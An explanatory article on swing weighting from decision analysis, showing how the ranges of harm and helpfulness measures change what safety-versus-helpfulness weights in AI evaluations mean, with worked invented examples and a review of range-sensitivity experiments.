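# Swing weighting: setting the relative weight of harm and helpfulness in AI evaluations

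## What a weight means when safety and helpfulness are added together

Swing weighting is a method from decision analysis for setting the weights in a score that adds several criteria together, such as safety and helpfulness. The weight on each criterion should depend on how much it is worth to move from the worst to the best level of that criterion among the options being compared.

AI evaluations have to weight safety against helpfulness when a single score covers both. Suppose an evaluator sends a model some harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon, and some legitimate ones. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is better. The fulfilled-request rate is the share of legitimate requests that it answers usefully, so higher is better. A model that refuses readily will tend to do well on the first measure and badly on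 the second. To put several such models in one ranking, the evaluator has to decide how much of a change in one rate is worth a given change in the other. Most people would start from a feeling like "safety matters more" and write down something like 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, but those two numbers alone don't determine the ranking.

### The additive model

The usual way to combine criteria is the additive model. For an option *x* with levels *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for each criterion, the total value is

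$$V(x) = w_1 v_1(x_1) + w_2 v_2(x_2) + \dots + w_n v_n(x_n)$$

Each *v* is a value function, which turns the measured level on one criterion into a score, and each *w* is a weight. The standard reference is a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Its manuscript first circulated as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), a working paper of IIASA, a research institute in Austria.

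To build a value function, the analyst first picks a range, the worst and best levels between which the weight is supposed to apply. The worst level usually scores 0 and the best 100. A level that scores 50 is worth halfway between the two (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978, *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*). The weights usually add up to one.

The value functions score every criterion from 0 to 100, whether its range covers something enormous or something trivial, so the weights have to make the criteria comparable. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt give the example of someone choosing an apartment who values a cut in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a cut in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. On the chosen scales, the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter commute 50, so rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the distance range had run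 only from 15 miles to 5, the same shorter commute would have scored 100 points, and rent would have needed ten times the weight. The ratio of the weights would have doubled even though the person's preferences were the same.

A weight converts points on one criterion into points on another, and the size of a point depends on the range chosen for each criterion.

Adding the criteria up also assumes that they don't interact in value, as Morton and Fasolo point out in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, a guide to the psychology behind multi-criteria methods. Here, a cut in the harmful-answer rate from 3% to 1% must be worth the same whether the model fulfils 70% of legitimate requests or 90%. An evaluator who thinks harmful answers matter more in a very capable and widely used model, and who sees the fulfilled-request rate as a sign of that, doesn't have additive values, and no choice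 of weights will represent those values.

Theorists have exact conditions for when scores can be added. The best known, mutual preferential independence, requires that preferences over any group of criteria not depend on the levels at which the other criteria are held fixed. Specialists can misunderstand each other about what this condition guarantees. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022) recounts an exchange in which Smith asked whether it was enough to ensure additivity. Dyer agreed, but with a reservation about value functions that analysts define independently of one another. Most evaluators would define them that way, scoring harmful answers first and helpfulness separately afterwards. For two criteria, a reasonable first check is to ask whether a cut in harm is worth the same at 70% helpfulness as at 90%.

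### One pair of weights, two winners

Take three models. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Harmful-answer rate | Fulfilled-request rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 70% |
| B | 2% | 85% |
| C | 3% | 90% |

Model A is the cautious one, and Model C is the most useful and the most often harmful. The evaluator asks a panel how important each criterion is, and the panel answers 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness. These are stated importance weights, which the panel gave without comparing any ranges.

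One common method is to use local scales, which give 0 to the worst result among the options being compared and 1 to the best. A harmful-answer rate of 3% then scores 0 and a rate of 1% scores 1, while a fulfilled-request rate of 70% scores 0 and a rate of 90% scores 1. Model B scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second.

- A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
- B: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
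- C: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

Model A wins comfortably, and C comes last.

The evaluator could also skip the rescaling, since both measures are already percentages. Replacing the harmful-answer rate with the safe-answer rate (99, 98 and 97) makes higher better on both measures, so the evaluator can apply the weights directly.

- A: 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 70 = 90.3
- B: 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 85 = 94.1
- C: 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 90 = 94.9

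Now C comes first and A last, the reverse of the earlier order, even though the models and the panel's weights are the same.

Raw percentages are a scale like any other, even though they can look neutral because the evaluator seems not to have changed them. They run from 0% to 100% on both criteria, which makes them a fixed reference scale, meaning its ends do not depend on the options being compared. These options use only a small part of the safety range. Between A and C, the weighted difference is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points on safety and 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on helpfulness, so helpfulness decides the comparison even though it has less than half the weight of safety.

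The same mistake occurs outside AI. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, adapts a textbook example in which a car buyer compares an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier gets 7.0, the Saturn about 4.1 and the Accord 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, but his own scores add up to 3.0). The Cavalier wins because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord, though it is the worst or joint worst on everything else. Monat thinks no reasonable person would buy it. When he corrects the weights for the narrow range of prices, the weight on price falls from 0.7 to about 0.18 and the Accord comes out well ahead.

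Monat's verdict is right if the buyer chose 0.7 with the full range of car prices in mind. But a buyer who would accept a car that is worse in every other respect to save $200 has made no mistake. We can't tell from the 0.7 alone which the buyer meant.

### The exchange rate

A quantity that stays the same whatever the scale makes these cases easier to read. The exchange rate is how many percentage points of fulfilled legitimate requests a person would give up to cut the harmful-answer rate by one point. When the value functions are straight lines, it follows from the weights and the ranges:

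$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\text{safety weight} / \text{safety range}}{\text{helpfulness weight} / \text{helpfulness range}}$$

The top of the fraction is how much one point of harmful answers changes the total score, and the bottom is how much one point of fulfilled requests changes it. On the local scales, the safety range is 2 points wide and the helpfulness range is 20, so the rate is (0.7 / 2) / (0.3 / 20) = 0.35 / 0.015, or about 23.3. On raw percentages, both ranges are 100 points wide, so the rate is (0.7 / 100) / (0.3 / 100), or about 2.33.

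At a rate of 23.3, the evaluator would accept the refusal of nearly a quarter of all legitimate requests to reduce harmful answers by one percentage point. At 2.33, the evaluator would accept the refusal of just over two in a hundred for the same reduction. A fulfils 15 points fewer requests than B and does one point less harm, so it ranks above B only at the higher rate. C fulfils 5 points more than B and does one point more harm, so it ranks above B only at the lower rate. The order is therefore A, B, C at 23.3 and C, B, A at 2.33.

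Even the claim that safety should have the larger weight means different things on different scales. On raw percentages it means an exchange rate above 1, but on the local scales it means a rate above 10, because the helpfulness range is ten times as wide as the safety range. A person could reasonably hold that one point of harmful answers is worth five points of fulfilled requests, and would then give safety the larger weight on raw percentages but the smaller weight on the local scales.

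The same reasoning shows how to carry a set of preferences from one scale to another. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the rule. Multiply each weight by the factor by which its range has grown or shrunk, then divide by the sum so that the weights again add up to one. Going from raw percentages to the local scales, the safety range shrinks to 0.02 of its old width and the helpfulness range to 0.2. The safety weight becomes

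$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.014}{0.074} \approx 0.19$$

and the helpfulness weight about 0.81. With these weights the local totals are 0.19 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.81 for C, in the same order as the raw percentages gave. In the other direction, an evaluator who wants raw percentages to reproduce A's victory on the local scales has to give safety a weight of about 0.96. A reader who saw only "safety 0.19" in one report and "safety 0.7" in another would probably conclude that the first evaluator cared much less about harm, when the two might agree completely.

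Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a 1977 nuclear waste problem that needed this correction because experts had given weights for ranges that were often much wider than the differences between the actual sites. Otway and Edwards, who ran the analysis, used the rule to recalculate the weights for those sites. They could do this because the experts' ranges were on record. If an evaluation reports only "0.7 for safety", without the range, nobody can recalculate the weight.

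The exchange rate varies along the scale when a value function is curved rather than straight. Dyer and Smith mention an application in which the project teams chose between straight, concave, convex and S-shaped curves. Suppose, in the invented example, that the evaluator values the step from 2% to 1% harmful answers more than the step from 3% to 2%, and so scores 2% at 0.4 on the local scale instead of 0.5. With the weights still at 0.7 and 0.3, the step from 3% to 2% is then worth about 18.7 points of fulfilled requests, and the step from 2% to 1% is worth 28. The figure of 23.3 is the average over the whole range, so it still correctly summarizes what the weights mean between the two ends, but it no longer applies to each step.

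### Importance without ranges

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for achieving less on another, and it lists 12 mistakes that keep people from finding useful trade-offs. The exchange rate above is a value trade-off in this sense, between an amount of harm and an amount of help.

Keeney's earlier book, *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), makes the point with lives and money. According to *Value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Keeney holds that it means nothing to say that minimizing casualties is five times as important as minimizing costs, but it does mean something to say that saving five million dollars is as desirable as preventing one casualty. The second statement gives an amount on each side, so a person can agree or disagree with it.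 The first could come from someone who would spend a thousand dollars to save a life or someone who would spend a billion.

When people call one thing more important than another, they often seem to mean something steady that doesn't change with the options in front of them. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt note that the ordinary meaning of importance suggests this, as in the saying that money is always the most important consideration. Monat goes further and argues that people naturally think in such general weights and are reluctant to alter them, so analysts should build scales with fixed ends to suit them. This proposal gives an importance weight a definite meaning, but only by tying it to a stated range, the one between the fixed ends. Somebody still has to choose those ends, and the person giving the weight has to have the same ones in mind. Suppose a panel member gives a weight of 0.7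 while picturing a model that answers every harmful request. If the evaluator then applies 0.7 to the gap between answering 3% and 1% of those requests, the evaluator is using a weight the panel member never gave for that range.

A swing weight removes that gap by including the range in the judgement. A swing is the move from the worst to the best level of a criterion's range, and judges state how much more important that move is on one criterion than on another (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt). The ranges have to be fixed before anyone gives a weight, and the questions have to refer to them. People asked directly how important each criterion is tend to ignore the ranges, as they did in Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995).

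On the local scales for Models A, B and C, setting the weights means comparing a cut in the harmful-answer rate from 3% to 1% with a rise in the fulfilled-request rate from 70% to 90%. A safety weight of 0.7 is right for someone who values the cut in harmful answers two and a third times as much as the rise in fulfilled requests. Someone who prefers the rise in fulfilled requests should give safety a weight below one half, even if they feel strongly that safety matters more.

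## How far people adjust weights when ranges change

The rule for carrying a weight from one range to another is easy to apply with a calculator, but panels usually set weights by judgement. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people's judgements follow the rule when a range widens or narrows. People usually adjust too little, and in some experiments they hardly adjust at all. The size of the shortfall depends a lot on how the researcher asks for the weight. There is less evidence on how often the shortfall changes a decision.

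### Two experiments with students

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran one of the early tests. They had 24 psychology students evaluate five apartments and five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, each on six criteria. The students judged the apartments by their own tastes and the sites from the position of a government official. The students gave the least important criterion a weight of 10 and the other criteria multiples of that. Their instructions were to take the ranges into account, and included a worked example in which a weight five times as large meant that losing a tenth of the score on that criterion was five times as bad.

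The students then did both problems again with one range changed. The range for break-ins per year went from 0–15 to 0–20 or the reverse, and the highest figure for environmental damage went from $12 million to $16 million or the reverse. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt used each student's own scores to calculate what the new weight on that criterion should have been.

Four students couldn't follow the instructions, which left 20 students and 40 new weights. Of the 40, 19 (48%) moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 didn't move. Most of the 19 moved too little. The paper reports only one correct answer, which seems to have come from a student whose weight on break-ins was so small (0.028) that it needed no visible change.

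The paper suggests that random variation between the two rounds could explain some of this, because the required changes were small, typically under 20% of the weight, and a real adjustment could have been hidden. The experiment didn't measure that variation directly, since no group gave its weights twice with nothing changed. But random variation should mostly cancel out in an average, and the paper lists every student's weights. In the 20 cases where the range grew, the average weight should have risen from 0.21 to 0.28, but it rose only to 0.22. In the 20 cases where the range shrank, it should have fallen from 0.28 to 0.23, but it stayed at 0.28. The students seem to have ignored the change, though 20 students is a small sample.

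In the second, much simpler experiment, 69 students considered three cars that did 30, 20 and 10 miles per gallon and otherwise differed only in how heavy they were. The experimenter told them that mileage, given that range, was twice as important as heaviness, so the weights were 0.667 and 0.333. The students then had to imagine that every car's mileage had doubled, to 60, 40 and 20. The range was now twice as wide, so mileage should have had four times the weight of heaviness, or 0.8 to 0.2.

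Of the 34 students who got the plainer wording, 24 said the weights should stay the same. Eight moved them the right way, five of them to exactly 0.8 and 0.2. The other 35 students got a wording that made clear the weights had to change and asked in which direction. Thirteen of them couldn't produce weights that added up to one, 14 went the wrong way and only 7 the right way. (The published counts for this group add up to 36, so one of them must be wrong.) Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt thought the second wording had confused people, and they asked readers to treat both experiments with much caution.

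The car task may also have misled some careful students, because miles per gallon is a poor guide to fuel use. Over 12,000 miles, a car that does 30 miles per gallon burns 800 gallons less than one that does 10, but a car that does 60 burns only 400 gallons less than one that does 20. A student thinking about fuel bills would have judged the new range worth half as much as the old one and lowered the weight on mileage. The experimenter's scores rose evenly with miles per gallon, not with fuel saved, but a student had to notice this to get the intended answer.

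### The range sensitivity index

A count of right and wrong directions leaves out how far people moved. To measure that, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, developed the range sensitivity index, which is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for the full adjustment. Monat gives the formula in an appendix. Write *w* for the weight before the range changed, *w*\* for the weight the person should give afterwards, and *ŵ* for the weight the person actually gives:

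$$\text{index} = \frac{\dfrac{\hat w}{1-\hat w} - \dfrac{w}{1-w}}{\dfrac{w^*}{1-w^*} - \dfrac{w}{1-w}}$$

Each fraction *w*/(1 − *w*) is the ratio of one weight to the sum of the others, like betting odds. The formula uses odds because they change in proportion to the range. If one range doubles and the others stay the same, the odds double.

In the car task, the odds were 2 before the change and should have been 4 afterwards. A student who answered 0.8 (odds of 4) had an index of 1, and one who left the weights alone had an index of 0. A student who answered 0.75 (odds of 3) would have had an index of 0.5. Someone who moves the wrong way gets a negative index. Counting only the direction of change gives full credit for even very small adjustments. One student in the gas plant task had a weight of 0.264 that should have risen to 0.369, but raised it only to 0.273. That counts as the right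 direction but gives an index of about 0.07.

Von Nitzsch and Weber tried the direct ratio method, in which people say how many times as important one criterion is as another, and a regression procedure, which infers weights statistically from people's judgements of whole options. People adjusted too little under both, though the bias was smaller with regression. Monat reports that their index values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. He reports the same mean for a 2005 marketing study by Gedenk and Sattler, with values from 0.07 to 0.73.

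Fischer's experiments compared three ways of asking people for weights. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes one of the problems, a choice between jobs with starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000. Vacation ranged from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 days in the other. With direct importance weights, people rated how important each criterion was over its range. The rated importance of vacation relative to salary did not increase when the range of vacation days doubled.

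With swing weights, people might say that going from 5 to 25 days was worth a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000. If they value every day equally, they should say a tenth when the range is only 10 to 20 days. With the trade-off method, people changed one end of the more important range, for example by lowering the top salary, until the two differences were worth the same to them. Monat gives the index for each method.

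| Way of asking in Fischer's experiments | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Direct importance weights | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-off method | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's own summary has the same pattern: swing and trade-off weights responded significantly, but less than they should have.

Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also tested the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method in which people compare criteria two at a time. Lin had people judge the options before the criteria, because some analysts had hoped this order would lead people to take the ranges into account. The resulting weights were significantly less sensitive to range than those from swing weighting and trade-offs, and so were direct ratio weights. A safety score built from pairwise questions about importance is therefore likely to have the same problem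 as one built from plain ratings.

A good weighting method needs more than range sensitivity. Fischer also found that the trade-off method gave more weight to the most important criterion than the other two methods did. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* reports an experiment in which 200 people weighted criteria for nuclear waste sites by four methods. The trade-off method did worst on internal consistency, meaning how well a person's rankings and numerical answers agreed within the same method. There were also doubts about how well swing weights agreed with an outside standard. In Fischer's figures, the trade-off method's lead over swing weights in range sensitivity is small at the lower end, so these other faults could easily determine the choice between them.

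An index below 1 means only that a person's weights for the wide and narrow ranges contradict each other. Either weight might reflect what the person wants, or neither might.

### Weights should move and exchange rates should not

Monat lists eight studies and concludes that people in all of them violated the principle that weights should change when ranges change. Several of the studies don't support that conclusion, because the researchers measured something else.

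In a 1991 paper, Beattie and Baron found no effect of range in five of six experiments. Monat counts this as people failing to adjust their weights, but by Baron's account, participants rated whole options and never stated weights. The options varied on two criteria, such as the cost of a purchase and the travel time to the shop, and the researchers inferred how much of one criterion made up for a change in the other. This exchange rate should stay the same when the range changes. If 50 extra minutes are worth $20 to someone, they should be worth $20 whether the prices on offer run from $20 to $40 or from $2 to $400. Baron welcomed the result because it suggested that ratings of whole options might be a reliable way to measure trade-offs.

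The two readings are compatible, because on a local scale a constant exchange rate requires a weight that changes with the range. People who kept the same exchange rate in Beattie and Baron's experiments were therefore adjusting their local weights to the range, which the students with the apartments failed to do. A 1976 experiment on Monat's list, by Levin, Kim and Corry, may belong with Beattie and Baron's. Its participants judged students' performance from two exam grades, and the weights did not vary with the range of the grades.

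Range had a substantial effect in only one of Beattie and Baron's six experiments, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't connect with anything they knew. Beattie and Baron thought this reasonable, because when a number has no outside meaning, people can only judge whether it is high or low by comparing it with the other numbers on the list. A panel member who has never seen a harmful-answer rate could be in the same position, not knowing whether 3% is alarming or ordinary.

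Later experiments made Baron less hopeful. Mellers and Cooke (1994) found range effects even where the numbers had an obvious meaning, such as the distance from an apartment to campus. Baron then asked 53 people about buying a CD player or a television set at shops that were different distances away. To cut the trip from an hour and a half to half an hour, they would pay about $16 extra on a $90 CD player and about $29 extra on a $270 television. Both choices saved an hour, so the amount they would pay should not have depended on what they were buying. Baron thinks people judge a change as a proportion of the total. If he is right, a panel might treat a cut in the harmful-answer rate from 3% to 1% much like a cut from 30% to 10%, because both remove two thirds of the harmful answers, although the second prevents ten times as many.

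Actual choices also shift with the range. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. One theory holds that a wider range of prices draws attention to price and makes buyers more sensitive to it. A rival theory, relative thinking, holds that any given price difference looks smaller against a wider range. The data fitted relative thinking, since price increases that widened the range led to more purchases. Somerville estimates that the average participant would pay around 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

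The effect can also differ between criteria. Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, widened the ranges of two criteria at once, one easier to evaluate than the other. Preference moved towards the option with more of the easier-to-evaluate criterion.

If a dollar really does matter less to a buyer when prices are more spread out, the buyer's weight on price should grow more slowly than the range, and an index below 1 would describe the buyer accurately. An evaluator still has good reason not to want such weights, because the harm done by an answer to a dangerous request doesn't depend on which other models were in the comparison. Baron argues more generally that value is about how far people achieve their goals, which depends on what happens and not on which options they considered. He allows exceptions, such as an $80 prize that disappoints because the first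 prize was $160, and exams marked on a curve.

Goldstein's 1990 study, which Monat also describes, is the main evidence that people adjust. Graduate students gave their preferences among apartments, and they changed their weights as the range of rents narrowed. Goldstein concluded that people do not keep to one general meaning of importance. He didn't calculate an index or check whether the adjustment was large enough, so his result is consistent with the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights and trade-offs.

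### Why people adjust too little

People may adjust weights too little because they understand "importance" in its ordinary sense, which stays the same when ranges change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt pointed out that people can usually rank criteria by importance before they have seen any options. Stewart and Ely found in 1984 that people comparing methods of pollution control gave swing weights that responded only weakly to range. They similarly suggested that the weights expressed general attitudes towards the criteria rather than specific trade-offs.

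The same thing happens in surveys that ask how much people would pay instead of asking for weights. Baron (1997) reviews many of them in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*. In one, people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In another, they would pay 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. Baron concludes that people attend to the importance of the kind of good and not to how much of it is at issue. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade) argues that dollar answers to such questions are better understood as expressions of attitude than as economic preferences, which would explain why the quantity makes so little difference. Someone who gives safety a weight of 0.7 may likewise be reporting how strongly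 they feel about safety.

Another explanation is that people use a range of their own. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that someone who rates the importance of break-ins pictures a plausible set of neighbourhoods. Raising the maximum in the experimenter's list from 15 to 20 doesn't alter that picture, so it gives the person no reason to change the weight. Beattie and Baron's made-up leadership scales fit this account, because people had no range of their own for them and followed the experimenter's. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results count against it, because weights based on people's "intuitive range" were no better than weights given for other ranges. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the ends of their intuitive range.

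Fischer's value comparison hypothesis is that the more a task makes people compare amounts of value across criteria, the more the resulting weights will respond to the range. People can say how important vacation is without considering any numbers, but to lower the top salary until it matches ten days of vacation, they have to think about how much ten days are worth. Fischer's results follow this pattern, and Lin's fit it too. Baron describes a 1996 experiment with Greene that went a step further by having people produce both amounts themselves. They gave a rise in taxes and a percentage cut in the land bought for national parks that seemed equally bad to them. Their answers were more consistent than when one of the amounts was given.

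These explanations can all be partly true. Fischer's hypothesis accounts well for the differences between methods, but it doesn't explain why even the best method scores below 1. A stable attitude that influences every answer, but has less influence when the question makes people look at amounts, would explain both. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt proposed to test this by dropping the word "importance" and asking how much more people would like one step than another. Fischer's swing questions come close to that test, and the index of 0.62 suggests that better wording removes a large part of the problem but not all of it.

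### Whether a stable weight is a mistake

According to Baron, Keeney called this insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake". Monat disagrees about where the mistake lies, and thinks people keep fixed weights because changing them would mean admitting that their values depend on the situation. Beattie and Baron speculated that people have a "true weight" that doesn't change with context and may have a moral basis.

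Monat's best example for this is bridge design. Schoner, Wedley and Choo argued in 1992 that safety becomes unimportant in choosing a bridge design once all the designs far exceed the safety standard. Monat answers that safety is still vital to the person deciding, and that only the small differences in safety have become unimportant. In Monat's view, the analyst should keep the weight the same and correct the scale, so that a small difference in safety produces a small difference in score. Many people who work on AI safety would feel the same discomfort if a method required them to give safety a weight of 0.19.

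Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had already identified two ways to handle this problem. An analyst can drop the notion of importance and ask people to compare amounts of value, or can keep importance and define the ranges to cover a plausible set of options instead of the available ones. The additive model doesn't favour either. If the ranges are fixed, the correct weight stays the same when the available options change, so a person who sticks to 0.7 is consistent.

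That defence doesn't cover a fixed weight on a local scale. In the invented example, with all three models in the comparison, a safety weight of 0.7 on local scales implies an exchange rate of about 23.3. If the evaluator drops Model C and keeps the weight, the safety range is one point and the helpfulness range is 15, so the exchange rate becomes (0.7 / 1) / (0.3 / 15) = 35. The evaluator's values would have to change just because a model was dropped. Monat wouldn't defend this either, since he argues against local scales.

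Monat's argument does require people to have reasonably definite ranges in mind when they say how important something is, and he admits that nobody has confirmed that they do. Von Nitzsch and Weber's result suggests that they may not, and so does the behavior of Goldstein's students, who did change their weights when the rents changed. In Monat's experiments, people chose the ends of the scales themselves. This bears on whether his remedy is practical, but it doesn't show that people were already using those ends before anyone asked. So there is little ground for assuming that a panel had a particular range in mind when it gave a weight of 0.7.

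### When the bias changes the decision

In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students adjusted their weights badly, but the correct weights would have led to a different best option in only 3 of the 40 cases. The researchers attribute this to a known property of additive models, that modest errors in the weights seldom change the order of the options.

In Monat's car example, by contrast, partial adjustment still leads to the wrong choice. The price range shrinks from the $8,000 the buyer has in mind to $200, so the weight on price should fall from 0.7 to about 0.18. Monat supposes that the buyer adjusts with an index of 0.62, the figure for Fischer's swing weights, which is well above the averages in the literature. The weight on price then falls only to about 0.51. The Cavalier scores 5.07 and the Accord 4.94, so the buyer picks the Cavalier.

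Monat's example is sensitive to small changes in the index. On local scales, the Cavalier gets full marks for price and none for anything else, while the Accord gets full marks for everything but price. The Cavalier therefore wins whenever price has more than half of the weight, which happens with any index below about 0.63. Monat's buyer has an index of 0.62 and narrowly misses the better car, while a buyer with an index of 0.65 would have chosen the Accord. Monat says he set the example up to show the error, with a heavily weighted criterion on which the options barely differ. It proves that an index of 0.62 can be too low, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

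The two results differ mainly in how much the ranges changed. In the student experiment the range shrank by a quarter or grew by a third, while Monat's price range shrank to a fortieth of its original size. A weight of 0.25 should fall to 0.20 when its range shrinks by a quarter, so a person who ignores that change is off by only 0.05.

For two criteria the size of the error has a simple formula. Let *r* be the index, and let *T* be the factor by which the range of one criterion has changed relative to the range of the other. Then

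$$\frac{\text{exchange rate implied by the new weights}}{\text{exchange rate the person started with}} = r + \frac{1-r}{T}$$

This follows from the definition of the index. The odds should be multiplied by *T*, but the person multiplies them by 1 − *r* + *rT*. The result is the person's factor divided by the correct one. With full adjustment, this ratio is 1 whatever happens to the range. With no adjustment, shrinking the range by a quarter inflates the exchange rate by a third, and shrinking it to a tenth of its size inflates the rate tenfold.

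Models A, B and C are a case of the second kind. Suppose the panel meant its weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to apply to raw percentages, an exchange rate of 2.33. The move to local scales narrows the safety range ten times as much as the helpfulness range, so *T* is 0.1. Model A beats Model B only at exchange rates above 15, and B beats C only at rates above 5. All the numbers for the models are invented, and the table's index values come from Fischer's experiments.

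| Index | Safety weight the panel would give | Implied exchange rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full adjustment) | 0.19 | 2.3 | C |
| 0.78 (trade-off method, highest) | 0.41 | 7.0 | B |
| 0.62 (swing weights) | 0.51 | 10.3 | B |
| 0.12 (direct importance) | 0.68 | 20.8 | A |
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.70 | 23.3 | A |

Choosing A is a worse mistake than choosing B. At the panel's original exchange rate, choosing B over C gives up 5 points of fulfilled requests for a cut in harm worth 2.3 points, a net loss of about 2.7. Choosing A over C gives up 20 points for a cut worth 4.7, a net loss of about 15. Swing weights and trade-offs both lead to the wrong model here, but the loss is much smaller than with a direct question about importance.

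The table is not a reliable forecast. Fischer's participants were judging jobs, and the vacation range that Baron describes changed by a factor of two, whereas the ranges here change by a factor of ten relative to each other, so the index may not carry over. A panel that answers swing questions from scratch also has no earlier weight of 0.7 to anchor on, so its answers might be closer to 0.19 than a revised weight would be, but they might not. The formula holds whatever the index is. The error grows as one range shrinks relative to the other, and it changes the winner when the distorted exchange rate crosses a point at which two options swap places. The students' apartments differed on six criteria, so the other five could dilute an error in one weight, but that can't happen when the score includes only harm and helpfulness and models gain on one by losing on the other.

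## How AI evaluations weight harm and helpfulness now, and how to read those weights

In AI work from 2025 and 2026, the weights on harm and helpfulness come from researchers' defaults, experts, other AI models and users. Those who were asked a question to produce the weights were usually asked about importance. The published weights are still useful, because a reader who knows the scales can work out the exchange rate they imply, whatever the people who set them had in mind.

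### Weights that researchers choose themselves

Many evaluations score an answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer either meets or fails. An AI model checks each criterion and a formula adds up the passes. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Criteria Matter* that rubric methods commonly give every criterion the same weight. Their example compares two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher because the minor criteria together outweigh the one for correctness. A rubric can also state the same criterion three times in different words, which unintentionally triples its weight.

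Equal weighting of pass/fail criteria is a value judgment that every move from fail to pass is worth the same. This judgment is easy to see because each criterion's range is simply fail to pass. Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't change it, so one more pass on a safety criterion still makes up for one fewer pass on any other.

In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) instead give percentage scores equal weight. They study model merging, which combines the parameters of several specialized versions of one model in chosen proportions. To find good proportions, they maximize the plain average of five scores from 0 to 100, for instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. Averaging five scores gives safety a fifth of the weight without anyone having to judge how much it should count.

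Other researchers adjust the weights until training goes well. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, uses a reward with several weighted parts. Its experiments compare weightings by training stability and the model's benchmark scores. Training became noticeably unstable when one part had four times the weight of the others, which is a good reason to avoid such weights. But training can also be stable under a weighting that implies an exchange rate its designers would reject if they saw it.

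According to *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), most methods for balancing helpfulness against harmlessness use fixed weights or tune them by rule of thumb. The paper's method uses no weights and puts trustworthiness strictly first.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives the most open account of where default weights come from, though it addresses a related problem, scoring the AI models that judge whether other systems behave safely. The paper states that its default weights reflect the researchers' prior view of how much damage each kind of failure does. Damage is a better starting point than importance because it prompts people to ask exactly what causes it. The paper adds that other applications may need other weights, and it reports the three components separately so that anyone who disagrees can reweight them without rerunning the test.

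### Weights from experts, AI models and users

Some researchers do base their weights on expert judgment. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) ranked seven models on fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety, and GPT-4o came first. Experts independently compared the criteria two at a time, using phrases from "no importance" to "absolute importance". A version of the analytic hierarchy process then turned these phrases into weights.

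Helpfulness wasn't one of the five criteria, but a panel weighing harm against helpfulness could easily use the same procedure. Experts who are unsure can give imprecise answers, such as "at least medium importance". But the verbal scale doesn't specify the worst and best levels of each criterion, so the weights are probably prone to the problem Lin found with the ordinary version of the process, where weights respond only weakly to the range between those levels.

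Yang and colleagues ask an AI model a similar question, giving it two rubric criteria and having it choose the more important one for judging answers to a particular prompt. They present each pair in both orders and count the comparison as a tie if the two choices disagree. Otherwise, the chosen criterion receives a fixed ratio over the other, and the analytic hierarchy process combines the ratios into weights. They report that these weights did better than equal ones on six sets of human preference judgements.

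The question is about importance, but this causes fewer problems here than it would with rates, because the person answering can see that each criterion runs from "fail" to "pass". The main problem is that the weights don't reflect how much more important one criterion is than another. The ratio of correctness to a friendly tone is the same as the ratio of a friendly tone to a heading, even if the first gap in importance is enormous and the second trivial. A criterion such as "avoids harmful content" also leaves the worst level undefined, since an answer could fail it by including a rude joke or instructions for a bomb.

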